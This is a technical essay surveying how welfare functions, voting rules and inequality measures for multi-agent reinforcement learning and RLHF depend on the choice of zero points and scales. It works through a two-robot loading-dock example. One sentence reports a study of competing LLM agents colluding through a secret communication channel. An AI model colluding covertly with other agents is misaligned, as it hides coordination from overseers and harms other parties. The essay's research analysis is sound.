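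A random policy is also easy to simulate. Suppose agent 1, acting at random, rams the dock in 40% of shifts, for a penalty of 30 points, and scores nothing in the rest. Its average return is then −12, and C wins. As with range normalization, the result depends on a penalty that neither robot incurs under A, B or C. It also depends on how the designer lists the actions, since listing the ramming action twice would raise the chance that a random policy picks it.

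A selfish equilibrium represents what the agents would do without an agreement. In the table, agent 1 is faster and occupies the dock, so it delivers 5 parcels and agent 2 packs nothing. This default excludes C, which would give agent 1 only 2. Equilibria don't depend on the agents' scales or offsets, so the default's returns rescale and shift with the agents' returns, as the proof requires. But a game may have several equilibria, and the one independent learners reach may depend on random starts and learning rates. This default also rewards agent 1 for being able to occupy the dock.

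Threats make that worse. In 1953 Nash extended his theory to let each agent choose what it would do if bargaining failed. Suppose agent 2 can do damage that lowers agent 1's return by 15 points. Agent 2 never has to carry out the threat, but measuring gains from that outcome makes its favourite, C, win. If agent 1 can destroy 5 crates and agent 2 can do nothing in return, A wins. An agent thus gets more of what it wants by becoming better at hurting the other.

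In 1955 the philosopher Richard Braithwaite used threats to divide the evenings between two neighbours, a pianist and a trumpeter, who can hear each other play. The trumpeter minds less when both play at once, so his threat to play anyway is stronger, and Braithwaite gave him more evenings. John Rawls objected that a rule based on people's capacity to intimidate isn't a conception of justice. His objection seems decisive against using threat values to measure welfare. Threat values may still help predict which agreements will last if the robots belong to rival owners who can carry out their threats.

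For the robots at this dock, doing nothing is probably the best zero point, because it doesn't depend on penalties, luck in training or the ability to do damage. In a game where standing idle is harmful, a designer would need another outcome that the agents' owners could accept as a starting point.

### One bad round

Bandit problems are a simple setting for these questions. A learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and tries to lose as little reward as possible while finding the best one. Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2026), in *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits*, multiply expected rewards across rounds instead of agents, which makes sense if each round affects a different person, such as a patient in a clinical trial. Their Nash regret is the best option's expected reward minus the geometric mean of the expected rewards over the rounds.

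They have to assume that no option has a negative expected reward, and they defend this by saying that trials usually test only treatments that earlier screening found beneficial on average. The result still depends heavily on where zero is set. If 99 patients have an expected benefit of 1 and one has an expected benefit of 0, the geometric mean is 0, the same as if nobody had benefited. Adding 1 to every reward before taking the mean and subtracting 1 afterward gives about 0.986.

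Sarkar and colleagues avoid such a collapse by randomizing. During the first phase, their algorithm spends about half the rounds on the options that provide the most information. In the rest, it picks at random from a set of options whose average expected reward is at least 1/(d + 1) of the best, where d is the number of features that describe an option. The formula uses each patient's expected reward before the random choice, so a patient who risks getting a useless treatment still contributes a positive number. Over T rounds, Nash regret shrinks in proportion to d/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

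Wang and Xu (2026), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits*, study agents that exchange information over an unreliable network, with every reward between 0 and 1. They prove that total regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T when the aim is Pareto efficiency, and no faster than T^(3/4) when it is Nash welfare. They interpret the difference as the extra regret that comes from pursuing fairness. But these are upper bounds on two different kinds of regret, so part of the difference may come from the proofs or the algorithm.

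### Nash welfare in RLHF

Rewards fitted to people's choices have no meaningful zero, so Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, had to supply one to use Nash welfare in RLHF. They record which party (a person or group) made each comparison, fit a separate reward for each party, and then choose one policy for everybody.

Their example has two equally large parties and three responses. One party values the responses at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other at 0, 1/2 and 1. Pooled comparisons can't distinguish the three responses. With a separate reward for each party, the products of the two parties' values are 0, 1/4 and 0, so the second response, the compromise, has the highest Nash welfare.

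Zhong and colleagues make every reward positive by adding the same constant, C0, to all of them. C0 must exceed the absolute value of any reward their model could assign before the addition. They acknowledge that a different C0 may lead to a different policy, though in their example the compromise wins with any constant because the three sums are equal.

The constant matters more when the sums differ. In the earlier example, the fitted rewards for annotator 1, who cared about parcels, were 2.5 for A, 1.5 for B and 0.5 for C. Annotator 2's rewards grew as that annotator's choices became more consistent. The table compares the sum with two versions of the product.

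| Annotator 2's rewards for A, B, C | Sum | Product, with D as zero | Product, with C0 = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.75, 1 | A | B | A |
| 0.75, 2.25, 3 | B | B | B |
| 1.25, 3.75, 5 | C | B | C |

If D is the zero point, maximizing the product selects B however consistent annotator 2 is, because consistency only multiplies that annotator's rewards by a factor. With a constant of 13, which would be allowed if the model's rewards could reach 12, maximizing the product gives the same choices as maximizing the sum. The more consistent annotator then has more influence again, which removes the main advantage of using a product.

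Zhong and colleagues prove that their method comes close to the best Nash welfare available for a given C0. With n comparisons from each of M parties, the shortfall is at most proportional to

C* · √((r² + d·r²·log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n),

with probability 1 − δ. Here d is the number of features that describe a response, r is the smaller number of dimensions along which the parties' tastes vary, and C* is larger when the comparisons tell us little about the best policy. More parties help, because they jointly reveal which dimensions matter. More data reduces the shortfall but can't show which C0 to use.

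A designer could instead measure each party's gain over the original model. The constant would then cancel, and consistency would again affect only the factors. But the designer would have to exclude any policy that left one party slightly worse off than the original model, which could be a severe restriction with many parties.

### An offset of 5 in a social dilemma

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, use Nash welfare to select and evaluate trained agents, not to train them. Their agents learn to care about one another's results without seeing one another's rewards, by estimating what they themselves would have earned in the other's place. The Nash welfare of a group is

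exp((1/N) · Σ log(1 + max(R_i + c, 0))) − 1,

where R_i is agent i's return averaged over many episodes and c is an offset. The offset is 5 in one game, Escape Room, and 0 in the others. The formula also contains two further choices about zero, since it adds 1 to every agent's number and treats any R_i + c below 0 as 0.

In Escape Room, five agents can leave through a door only if at least three of them pull a lever at the same time. An agent loses 1 point for pulling and earns 10 for leaving. The highest possible total is 17, with two agents at 10 and three at −1. If the same three agents always pull the lever, Nash welfare is 6.96. In another version, the agents keep a record of who has done well in past episodes, and different agents pull the lever over time. The total falls to 13.08, but the worst-off agent gains 1.27 per episode and Nash welfare rises to 7.50.

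Mohamed and colleagues report no results for other offsets in this game, but we can calculate the effect from their figures. A geometric mean never exceeds the average, so the group that shares the lever can score at most c + 13.08/5.

| Offset c | Nobody pulls the lever | Same agents always pull it | Agents share the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.61 | About 2.0 to 2.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.96 | 7.50 |
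| 15 | 15 | 17.69 | At most 17.62 |

Sharing wins at offsets of 0 and 5, but the fixed roles win at 15, even if we assume that the sharing group divides its points equally. An offset of 0 is also flawed, because it treats the agents who lose a point as if they had broken even, and would do so however much they lost.

In Clean Up, five agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans the river. The method with the highest total return gives each agent a share in the others' true rewards. Its groups harvested 1,405 apples on average, but their Nash welfare was only 65 and the poorest agent got about 5 apples. The method with the highest Nash welfare uses agents that estimate each other's rewards and dislike inequality. Its groups harvested 1,353 apples, with a Nash welfare of 270 and about 252 apples for the poorest agent. The 95% interval around the first total is plus or minus 316, so the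 two harvests may not differ.

This comparison doesn't depend on the offset of 5, because the offset in Clean Up is 0 and zero means eating no apples. Only a very large offset would reverse it. If the agents in the less equal group got 500, 450, 400, 50 and 5 apples, their Nash welfare would overtake the other group's only at an offset of about 1,900.

The added 1 has a larger effect when an agent gets nothing. If four agents get 382.5 apples each and the fifth gets none, an ordinary geometric mean is 0, but the formula gives about 116. If an apple earned 0.1 points instead of 1, the formula would give 17.8 points, the equivalent of 178 apples. With the added 1, even rescaling every agent's returns by the same factor can change how Nash welfare ranks outcomes, which does not happen with the sum or the minimum.

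In Commons Harvest, agents can fire a beam that deducts 50 points from the target, so returns can fall far below zero. One method had an average total return of −1,604 but a Nash welfare of 15.0, while another gathered 657 apples and had a Nash welfare of 5.6. The uncertainty around the negative total is very large, which suggests that a few runs with heavy losses produced most of it. The formula replaces negative returns with zero, so those runs count no worse than one in which nobody earns anything.

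The highest Nash welfare in this game, 42.0, came from a control method whose agents ignored one another. Mohamed and colleagues therefore warn against treating high Nash welfare as evidence of cooperation, and report it alongside the total return and the lowest return.

### Agents with different welfare functions

So far, one designer has chosen a welfare function for all the agents. Stastny and colleagues consider agents that different organizations train separately, each with its own idea of a good joint outcome. In one of their games, both players get nothing unless they choose the same option. One option pays 4 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, and the other pays 2 to each. The first option has the higher sum, 5 to 4, and the second has the higher minimum, 2 to 1. The product is 4 for both options, but the product of the players' expected payoffs is highest, at 4.5, if they choose between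 the options by tossing a fair coin that both can see.

They trained agents to follow the policy that maximizes a given welfare function and to punish a partner that deviates from it. Some agents maximized the sum and others a welfare function that penalizes inequality. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, independently trained agents usually cooperated. In the game above and a more complex one with coins on a grid, independently trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together if they had the same welfare function, and much worse if they had different ones. In the coin game, some agents also treated a partner's pursuit of a different welfare function as cheating and punished it.

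These experiments didn't include Nash welfare, and they assumed that each agent knew the other's reward function. In practice, agents could also disagree about normalization. If both robots' owners want the highest sum but one counts crates and the other counts bottles, one robot will aim for A and the other for C. If both want the highest product, the units don't matter, but the owners may still disagree about whether to measure gains relative to standing idle or to a selfish equilibrium.

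The same dependence on units affects one of the paper's arguments. Stastny and colleagues say that no impartial welfare function would rank payoffs of (1, 11) above (15, 10). Multiplying player 2's payoffs by 20 changes the pairs to (1, 220) and (15, 200), and the sum is then higher for the first pair, 221 to 215. The product, measured from zero, is still higher for the second.

Their remedy is to give each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. When an agent detects that its partner is following a different function, it draws again from its own set instead of punishing. In the simpler game, coordination then failed only when the two sets had no welfare function in common. But an agent that accepts either the sum or the inequality-averse function will end up following the inequality-averse one whenever its partner accepts nothing else. Each owner therefore has a reason to make its own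 agent less flexible than it would like the other to be.

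## Rules that use only each agent's ranking of policies

Nash welfare doesn't depend on the agents' scales, but it needs a zero point for each agent. A voting rule needs neither, because it uses only each agent's ranking of the policies. The Borda count, for example, gives a policy one point for every policy that an agent ranks below it, then adds up the points from all the agents. It doesn't satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem, so the result can depend on which other policies are in the list.

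### The Borda count at the loading dock

The table shows the two robots' Borda points before and after adding a joint policy G. Under G the robots behave much as they do under C, but both waste part of the shift.

| Joint policy | Returns | Points without G | Total | Points with G | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | (0, 0) | 0 + 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 |
| A | (10, 1) | 3 + 1 | 4 | 4 + 1 | 5 |
| B | (6, 3) | 2 + 2 | 4 | 3 + 2 | 5 |
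| C | (2, 4) | 1 + 3 | 4 | 2 + 4 | 6 |
| G | (1, 3.5) | – | – | 1 + 3 | 4 |

Without G, the three working policies tie, because the count doesn't depend on how much each agent gains or loses. The policies would still tie if agent 2 packed 1.01 crates under B instead of 3, although moving from A to B would then give agent 1 four fewer parcels and agent 2 only a hundredth of a crate more.

Adding G breaks the tie in favour of C. Both robots prefer C to G, so C gains two points, while A and B gain one each. Adding a slightly worse version of A instead, with returns of (9, 0.5), would make A win, and adding a slightly worse version of B, with returns of (5, 2), would make B win. The Borda count is therefore vulnerable to near-copies. G doesn't affect range normalization, because it extends neither robot's range. But the Borda count removes the influence of extreme penalties. Adding E, the policy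 of ramming the dock, still gives a three-way tie, however large the penalty.

Multiplying an agent's reported returns no longer gives the agent more influence, but misreporting its ranking can. If agent 1's owner claims that the agent ranks the original four policies A, D, B, C, then A wins with 4 points, and B and C get 3 each.

### From a list of policies to a volume

A Markov game usually has too many policies to list. With 243 states and six actions, there are about 10^189 ways to assign an action to every state. In the policy aggregation work mentioned earlier, Alamdari and colleagues measure the volume of the policies an agent likes less than a given one, instead of counting them. They assume that one controller picks all the actions, so each action for the two robots is a joint action.

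The construction starts from how often a policy π does each thing. Let d(s, a) be the long-run share of time steps in which the environment is in state s and the controller takes action a. (With discounting, later steps count for less.) Agent i's average return is then

J_i(π) = Σ d(s, a) · R_i(s, a),

where R_i(s, a) is its reward for that action in that state. The numbers d(s, a) can't be negative, they add up to 1, and the time spent in each state must equal the time that flows into it from all states. These linear conditions define a many-sided solid, the state-action occupancy polytope. Each point in it corresponds to a policy, because dividing d(s, a) by the total time spent in s gives the probability of taking action a there.

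An agent's rank of a policy is the share of this solid's volume that it likes no better:

F_i(J_i(π)) = volume of the points with return at most J_i(π) / total volume.

For the two robots, suppose the controller makes one choice per shift among D, A, B and C. A policy is a lottery over these four, and the polytope is a tetrahedron with one choice at each corner. The lotteries that give agent 1 more than the 6 parcels it gets from B form a smaller tetrahedron at A's corner. This covers the whole edge towards B, half the edge towards C and 40% of the edge towards D, so its share of the volume is 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Agent 1 therefore ranks B at 80%. Similar calculations give the rest of the table.

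| Policy | Returns | Agent 1's rank | Agent 2's rank | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | (0, 0) | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| A | (10, 1) | 100% | 8% | 1.08 |
| B | (6, 3) | 80% | 92% | 1.72 |
| C | (2, 4) | 7% | 100% | 1.07 |
| Equal chances of all four | (4.5, 2) | 52% | 50% | 1.02 |
| 90% B, 10% A | (6.4, 2.8) | 85% | 86% | 1.71 |

B now clearly beats A and C because a ranking of lotteries contains more information than a ranking of four policies. It shows, for example, that agent 1 is indifferent between B and a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of D. As in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, such comparisons fix an agent's returns up to scale and offset, so these rankings contain as much information as cardinal returns. If agent 2 packed only 1.01 crates under B, A would have the highest sum of ranks among the four policies.

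Ranks don't reflect how much one agent has at stake compared with another. In the earlier example, a third robot earns 10 cents under A and nothing otherwise. It ranks A at 100% and B at 0%, so A overtakes B, 2.08 to 1.72, as it did under range normalization.

### Voting and veto rules

Alamdari and colleagues adapt several rules to these ranks:

- the Borda rule picks the policy with the highest sum of ranks;
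- α-approval picks the policy that the most agents rank at α or higher, and with α = 1, when agents approve only their best policies, it is the plurality rule;
- the max-quantile rule makes the lowest rank among the agents as high as possible;
- the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981, contains every policy that no group of agents can block. A group that makes up a share x of the agents can block a policy if all its members prefer some set of policies with more than 1 − x of the volume.

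A simple procedure finds a policy in the veto core, up to a small margin. Each of the N agents in turn removes the remaining policies it likes least, up to about 1/N of the total volume. Any policy left at the end qualifies.

With two robots, each makes up half the agents, so each can block any policy that it ranks below 50%. Agent 2 blocks A and agent 1 blocks C, but B is in the core. The Borda rule picks B with probability 97% and A with 3%. The max-quantile rule picks A with probability 10%, which puts both robots at about 85%. At α = 0.8, both robots approve B.

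At α = 0.9 no policy gets two approvals and many get one, including A, B and C. Alamdari and colleagues break such ties by picking the policy with the highest sum of returns. In the robots' original units, that would be A if the designer counts crates and C if the designer counts bottles. But they range-normalize all rewards first, which would make B win. Normalizing doesn't affect the ranks, but the tie-break adds up returns, so its result depends on the exchange rate that range normalization sets.

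### A guarantee for every agent

Some policy always ranks at 1/e (about 37%) or higher for every agent, however many agents there are and whatever they want. More precisely, with ℓ state-action pairs, Alamdari and colleagues guarantee a rank of at least

((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ−1),

which falls towards 1/e as ℓ grows. For the robots' four joint actions it is about 42%.

The proof uses the polytope's centroid, its centre of mass. An agent's return is a linear function of position, so the points that give it the same return as the centroid lie on a flat cut through the centroid. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any such cut through a convex solid leaves at least a share (k/(k + 1))^k of the volume on each side, where k is the number of dimensions (here at most ℓ − 1). The points that the agent likes no better than the centroid therefore make up at least that share of the polytope's volume. This is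 true for every agent, so the centroid satisfies them all.

The bound can't be improved, as an example with one state, ℓ actions and ℓ agents shows. Each agent loses a point whenever the controller takes its least favourite action, which is different for each agent. Under any policy, at least one action has probability 1/ℓ or more. For the agent who likes that action least, the policies that are at least as bad make up no more than ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ−1) of the volume. Alamdari and colleagues' own example has the signs the wrong way round. Each agent wants a different action, so an equal mix ranks at about 63% for everyone when ℓ is large.

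The centroid is rarely a good choice, because it ignores the agents' preferences. For the robots, it is the equal mix of all four policies, and both robots do better under B. The max-quantile rule does at least as well as the centroid for the agent with the lowest rank, and often much better.

In a large environment, a policy that ranks high for an agent may still give it little of its possible return. Suppose there are 100 actions in one state and an agent wants only one of them. A policy that takes that action 4.5% of the time ranks above 99% of policies for this agent, because almost all mixtures of the 100 actions give that action a small probability. Raising the probability from 4.5% to 100% adds only one percentage point to the agent's rank. The Borda rule would therefore give up nearly all of this agent's possible return to raise another agent's rank by slightly more than one percentage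 point.

### Which rules a computer can apply

The max-quantile rule is fairly easy to compute. For any target rank q, the designer works out the return each agent needs to reach that rank. A linear program then checks whether some policy gives every agent at least its required return, and a binary search finds the highest q for which such a policy exists. The volumes used to work out the required returns can be hard to compute exactly, but fast randomized methods approximate them.

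Plurality is much harder to compute. Alamdari and colleagues show that an algorithm for it could also find the largest independent set in a graph, meaning the largest set of points with no two joined by a line. They create a state for each line, where the controller must pick one of the line's two ends, and an agent for each point, who wants that point picked every time. Two agents can both get everything they want only if no line joins their points. For any small positive ε, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a 1/n^(1/2 − ε) share of the highest possible number of approvals from n agents, unless P = NP.

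Finding the α-approval winner exactly is also NP-hard for any α above 7/8. When α is at most 1/e, everyone approves the centroid, so the problem is easy. Alamdari and colleagues don't establish how hard the problem is for values in between, or for the Borda rule, which they suspect is also NP-hard. In their experiment, they use mixed-integer programs for approval voting and an approximation based on linear programming for the Borda rule. On problems with 243 states, six actions and ten agents, each rule took under ten minutes once the ranks had been estimated, but they say going beyond thousands of agents, states or actions will need better algorithms.

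### The warehouse experiment

The test involves five warehouses, each of which is normal, at risk or having an incident. At each step, the controller can inspect one warehouse, which returns it to normal, or do nothing. Each warehouse that it doesn't inspect deteriorates by one stage with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. An agent loses points whenever a warehouse it cares about is having an incident and the controller isn't inspecting that warehouse. The basic penalty is between 100 and 250 points, depending on the warehouse, and every agent also loses 1 point for each inspection. The test multiplies each agent's penalties by a random factor between 0.25 and the number of agents. With five agents, one agent's penalties can therefore be 20 times another's for the same kind of incident.

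In one scenario, five agents each care about a different warehouse. In the other, ten agents care about random subsets of the warehouses. The table gives averages over ten random versions of each scenario. The Gini index is 0 when all agents do equally well and rises with inequality. Nash welfare here is the geometric mean.

| Rule | Gini, five agents | Nash welfare, five agents | Gini, ten agents | Nash welfare, ten agents |
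|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of returns | 0.439 | 0.05 | 0.202 | 0.57 |
| Egalitarian (leximin) | 0.286 | 0.22 | 0.213 | 0.47 |
| 80% approval | 0.123 | 0.52 | 0.135 | 0.67 |
| 90% approval | 0.079 | 0.53 | 0.126 | 0.67 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.54 | 0.103 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.54 | 0.063 | 0.65 |

The sum rule gave almost no weight to one agent, and the egalitarian rule also produced unequal results. Both rules used raw rewards, so agents with larger random factors influenced them more. The max-quantile rule gave the most equal results in both scenarios, though with ten agents its Nash welfare was slightly lower than under the approval and Borda rules.

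However, Alamdari and colleagues calculated all these scores from range-normalized returns. They therefore evaluated rules that avoid comparing agents' returns by comparing those returns, each on a scale from the agent's worst to its best. If that comparison is good enough for the evaluation, a designer could also use it to choose the policy. The random factors multiply the penalties but not the 1-point inspection cost, so range normalization removes most but not all of their effect. The natural alternatives to the ranking rules are therefore to maximize the sum, minimum or product of normalized returns, which the experiment didn't test. A rule that maximized the product would, by definition, have scored at least as high as every other rule on Nash welfare. The experiment shows that ranks work better than adding rewards on arbitrary scales, but not that they work better than range normalization.

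The random factors also tilt the test in favour of ranks. If the penalties were losses in dollars, an agent with penalties 20 times as large would have 20 times as much to lose, and giving it more weight could be right.

Alamdari and colleagues estimated the ranks by sampling 500,000 random policies for each version and fitting a smooth curve to each agent's returns. In an environment of this size, a well-chosen policy may give an agent a higher return than every policy in the sample. The policy's estimated rank for that agent then depends on how the fitted curve behaves beyond the data.

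### Duplicate actions

The polytope avoids one source of arbitrariness in spread normalization, where ten copies of C changed the exchange rate. The polytope already contains C, so training C ten times changes no volumes. But the volumes depend on how the designer lists the actions.

Suppose A and C are the only options and the controller picks A with probability p. Agent 1 ranks this policy at p and agent 2 ranks it at 1 − p, so the max-quantile rule tosses a fair coin. Now suppose agent 2 can pack crates with its left or its right arm, and the designer lists these as two versions of C. The polytope becomes a triangle with two corners for C. Agent 2's rank falls to (1 − p)², agent 1's rises to 1 − (1 − p)², and the two ranks are equal when C has a probability of about 71%. With ten versions of C, that probability is about 93%. Listing the versions separately doesn't change what the robots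 can do, but policies that favour C now fill most of the polytope's volume, so a fair coin toss ranks low for agent 2.

The effect is smaller when a good compromise exists. With A, B, C and D available, listing C twice changes the max-quantile choice from 90% B and 10% A to 89% B and 11% C.

A designer can merge exact duplicates, but near-duplicates are harder to handle. Language models often express the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues explain that these variants can change the rewards a pooled Bradley–Terry model learns, because that model ranks responses by a version of the Borda count. One remedy weights each response by the share of the response space that is closer to it than to any other response. Responses in a crowded region then get small weights, and adding one more paraphrase changes little. But the designer has to choose how to measure the distance between responses.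 For the robots, the designer could compare policies by their actions or by their returns, and the two measures could give different weights.

### Choosing the distribution openly

Another reply is to accept that ranks depend on how much each alternative counts, and to choose those weights deliberately. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up also co-authored by Procaccia, takes this approach to finding a statement that a divided group can accept. It defines the veto core using a probability distribution over statements instead of a volume.

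They argue that common alternatives should sometimes count for more. Suppose a language model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority the other 1%. The minority can block the insult because it prefers 99% of the model's outputs to it. A voting rule that ignores duplicates would treat the neutral summaries as a single option, so the insult could win if a slight majority preferred it.

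Chooi and colleagues also show that weighting alternatives equally by volume can give bad results. Suppose the alternatives are all the numbers from 0 to 1, and 99 voters like only 0 while one voter likes only 1. Single points have no volume, so a volume-based Borda count may pick a number that nobody likes. One solution they suggest is to give each alternative a probability proportional to its total utility, after scaling each voter's utilities to add up to 1. This distribution is more sensible, but it requires normalizing and adding utilities, which a designer who distrusts comparisons between agents was trying to avoid.

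Their algorithm also avoids computing volumes, by sampling alternatives and repeatedly asking a randomly chosen voter to strike out the worst one left. To find an alternative in the veto core with a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, it needs about 11,000 samples, however many voters there are. In experiments with 100 simulated voters and 100 statements on each topic, each method was given only 20 voters and 20 statements. On abortion, the average margin needed to put the chosen statement in the core was 0.0008 for a rule designed to find the core, 0.0075 for Borda, 0.087 for plurality and 0.061 for a random choice, so plurality did worse than chance. Borda's good result is more informative than that of the first rule, which was designed to find what the experiment measures.

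The margin would matter more for policies in a large Markov game. A group, even one that includes every agent, can't block a policy if the set of policies it prefers is smaller than the margin. When good policies are rare, all of them together may be smaller than the margin, so the algorithm can return a mediocre policy. Sampling from policies that training has improved would help, but the ranks would then depend on the training method.

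### Bounded influence without ranks

Using only ranks reliably limits how much an agent can gain from having larger returns. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) finds the same effect among agents that adjust their policies in response to one another. Doubling one agent's rewards doubles its contribution to the group's choice if the agents respond to the sizes of rewards, but its contribution stays bounded at any scale if they respond only to which outcome each agent prefers. Even with this bound, agents that receive equal attention can have unequal influence, because an agent that optimizes harder has more influence.

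Nash welfare can offer a similar protection without measuring any volumes. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) treats writing a statement as a series of choices and looks for a policy in the ex-ante core. A policy is usually said to be in this core if no group can block it, meaning that no group could make all its members better off if given control with a probability equal to its share of the agents. In a small test with three options at each of four steps, the policy with the highest Nash welfare stayed in the core as the agents' preferences became more polarized, whereas groups could increasingly block the policy with the highest sum of returns.

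The first result has a short proof. If π* has the highest product of gains and lotteries are allowed, then for any other policy π the ratios g_i(π)/g_i(π*) add up to at most N, because otherwise mixing a little of π into π* would raise the product. Now suppose a group of m agents could use its m/N chance of control to make all its members better off than under π*. Each member's ratio would then exceed N/m, so the m ratios would add up to more than N, which contradicts the bound.

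If each robot acted alone, it would control half the shifts, so agent 1 would average 5 parcels and agent 2 would average 2 crates. Policy B gives them 6 and 3, so it is in the core. Agent 2 can block A, and agent 1 can block C. Listing C twice doesn't change these figures, but changing the default outcome does. If the robots measure their gains from agent 1's threat, which leaves agent 2 at −5, agent 2 can no longer block A.

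## Inequality measures and inequity-averse rewards

A designer can use ranks to choose a policy without deciding which agent is better off. Measuring inequality requires that decision, so the agents' levels must be comparable. Under B, agent 1 has more than agent 2 if the designer counts crates (6 to 3), but less if the designer counts bottles (6 to 30). Researchers use such comparisons to score trained agents and to train agents whose rewards penalize inequality.

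### The Gini index of returns

The most common measure is the Gini index. For N agents with returns u_i, it is

G = Σ_i Σ_j |u_i − u_j| / (2N · Σ_i u_i).

The numerator adds up the differences between agents, counting each pair twice, and the denominator depends on the total return. For B, with returns of (6, 3), the index is 6/36, or about 0.17. If no return is negative, the index ranges from 0, when all agents have the same return, to (N − 1)/N, when one agent has all of the return.

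| Change | G for A | G for B | G for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Agent 2's returns × 10 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Both agents' returns + 10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Both agents' returns − 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Policy A is the least equal of the three when the designer counts crates, but perfectly equal when the designer counts bottles. Under B, adding 10 to both returns leaves the gap between the robots at 3 but raises the total from 9 to 29, so the index falls. Subtracting 4 from both returns instead cuts the total to 1 and raises the index to 1.5, outside its usual range. Under C, the same subtraction makes the total negative, and the index drops below zero, the value for perfect equality.

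The textbook *Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics* (2013) introduces the Gini index for ratio-scaled variables, which have a real zero. *Beware the Gini Index!* (2021) warns that the index doesn't apply when the mean is zero and may leave its range when some values are negative, but says an adjusted definition easily fixes this. Raffinetti, Siletti and Vernizzi (2015), in *On the Gini coefficient normalization when attributes with negative values are considered*, point out that negative values arise in surveys of families' financial assets. An adjustment may be enough for such data, because a family with neither assets nor debts really has zero. With agents' returns, however, an adjusted index can stay within its range and still depend on an arbitrary zero.

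*Individual and collective gains from cooperation and reciprocity* (2026), for example, divides by the sum of the payoffs' absolute values and replaces N with N − 1, which keeps the index between 0 and 1. But adding 10 to both returns under B still lowers the index from 0.33 to 0.10. With two agents, the index also equals 1 whenever one agent gains and the other loses, however small the amounts. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) adds a small constant to the average in the denominator to prevent division by zero, but with returns of (1.5, −1.5) and a constant of 0.01, the index would be 75.

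A designer can avoid the problem with offsets by multiplying the average return by 1 − G. For two agents this gives (3 × lower return + higher return)/4, which is the generalized Gini rule from the earlier comparison of welfare functions. B scores 3.75. The two changes of offset move this score to 13.75 and −0.25, a shift equal to the constant added each time. The two agents' returns still need a common scale factor.

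### Equality scores in social-dilemma experiments

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) used 1 − G as an equality score for agents that share a limited resource. It reported the score alongside the total return and two other measures, because no single number describes such a group well. Ranking by equality alone would put returns of (1, 1) above (6, 3). More recently, *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) applied the score to groups of language-model agents with unequal power.

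An equality score has a clear meaning when every agent earns one point per apple and nobody loses points. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in HarvestPatch, where apples stop growing if the agents eat too many. Populations of altruistic agents had the highest total return, about 1,553 points, but an equality score of only 0.29. A few agents collected most of the reward, which the total return doesn't show.

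Equality scores are much harder to interpret when the group's total return is near zero. HarvestPatch and Cleanup, the river-cleaning game described earlier, both include a beam that takes 1 point from its user and 50 from its target, so one hit cancels 50 apples. In Cleanup, McKee and colleagues' selfish populations had an average total return of −9.9 and an equality score of 0.16. The usual formula gives a score of at least 1 for any group with a negative total, so the 0.16 must come from some adjustment or from averaging over groups and episodes with very different totals. Their prosocial populations had an equality score of 0.54 and a total of 1.1 points, so the score may mostly reflect chance differences in who got an apple.

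*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) takes more precautions, calculating equality from cumulative scores, which keeps the inputs non-negative, and excluding games with totals near zero when it checks the result game by game. Giving agents a secret communication channel lowered equality from 0.741 to 0.595 in Liar's Bar, a bluffing game, and from 0.937 to 0.670 in Cleanup.

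Even when returns have a clear zero, their units still have to be chosen. In the Clean Up experiments described earlier, Mohamed and colleagues also gave two of the five agents 2 points per apple instead of 1. Under every training method, these two ate about as many apples as the others and ended with about twice the return. If every agent eats 250 apples, the equality score is 1 when computed from apples and 0.83 when computed from points. Points are the better measure only if the two agents benefit twice as much from each apple.

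When a designer combines inequality with the total, rescaling every agent's returns by the same factor can change which option wins. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) maximizes a weighted sum of total utility and a fairness measure, which may be based on the variance between agents. Suppose the designer of the two robots subtracts the variance from the total. A, B and C then score −9.25, 6.75 and 5, so B wins. If one point stands for ten parcels or ten crates, the totals shrink by a factor of 10 and the variances by a factor of 100. The scores become 0.90, 0.88 and 0.59, so A wins.

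### Inequity aversion

Researchers can also build the comparison into each agent's reward. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people lose utility both from having less than others and from having more:

U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) · Σ_j max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ_j max(r_i − r_j, 0)

The sums run over the other agents. The weight α sets how much an agent dislikes being behind (loosely, envy), and β sets how much it dislikes being ahead (loosely, guilt).

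Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended this to games with many steps. Since agents receive rewards at different times, they compare a running total in which older rewards fade:

e_i(t) = γλ·e_i(t − 1) + r_i(t),

where γ is the discount factor and λ controls how fast the rewards fade. In Cleanup, groups of five agents that disliked being ahead collected more apples, with two of them consistently cleaning the river. In Harvest, another game about not eating too many apples, a single agent that disliked being behind was enough to preserve the apples. It did so by fining agents that took too many, and the group lost a lot of its reward to fines.

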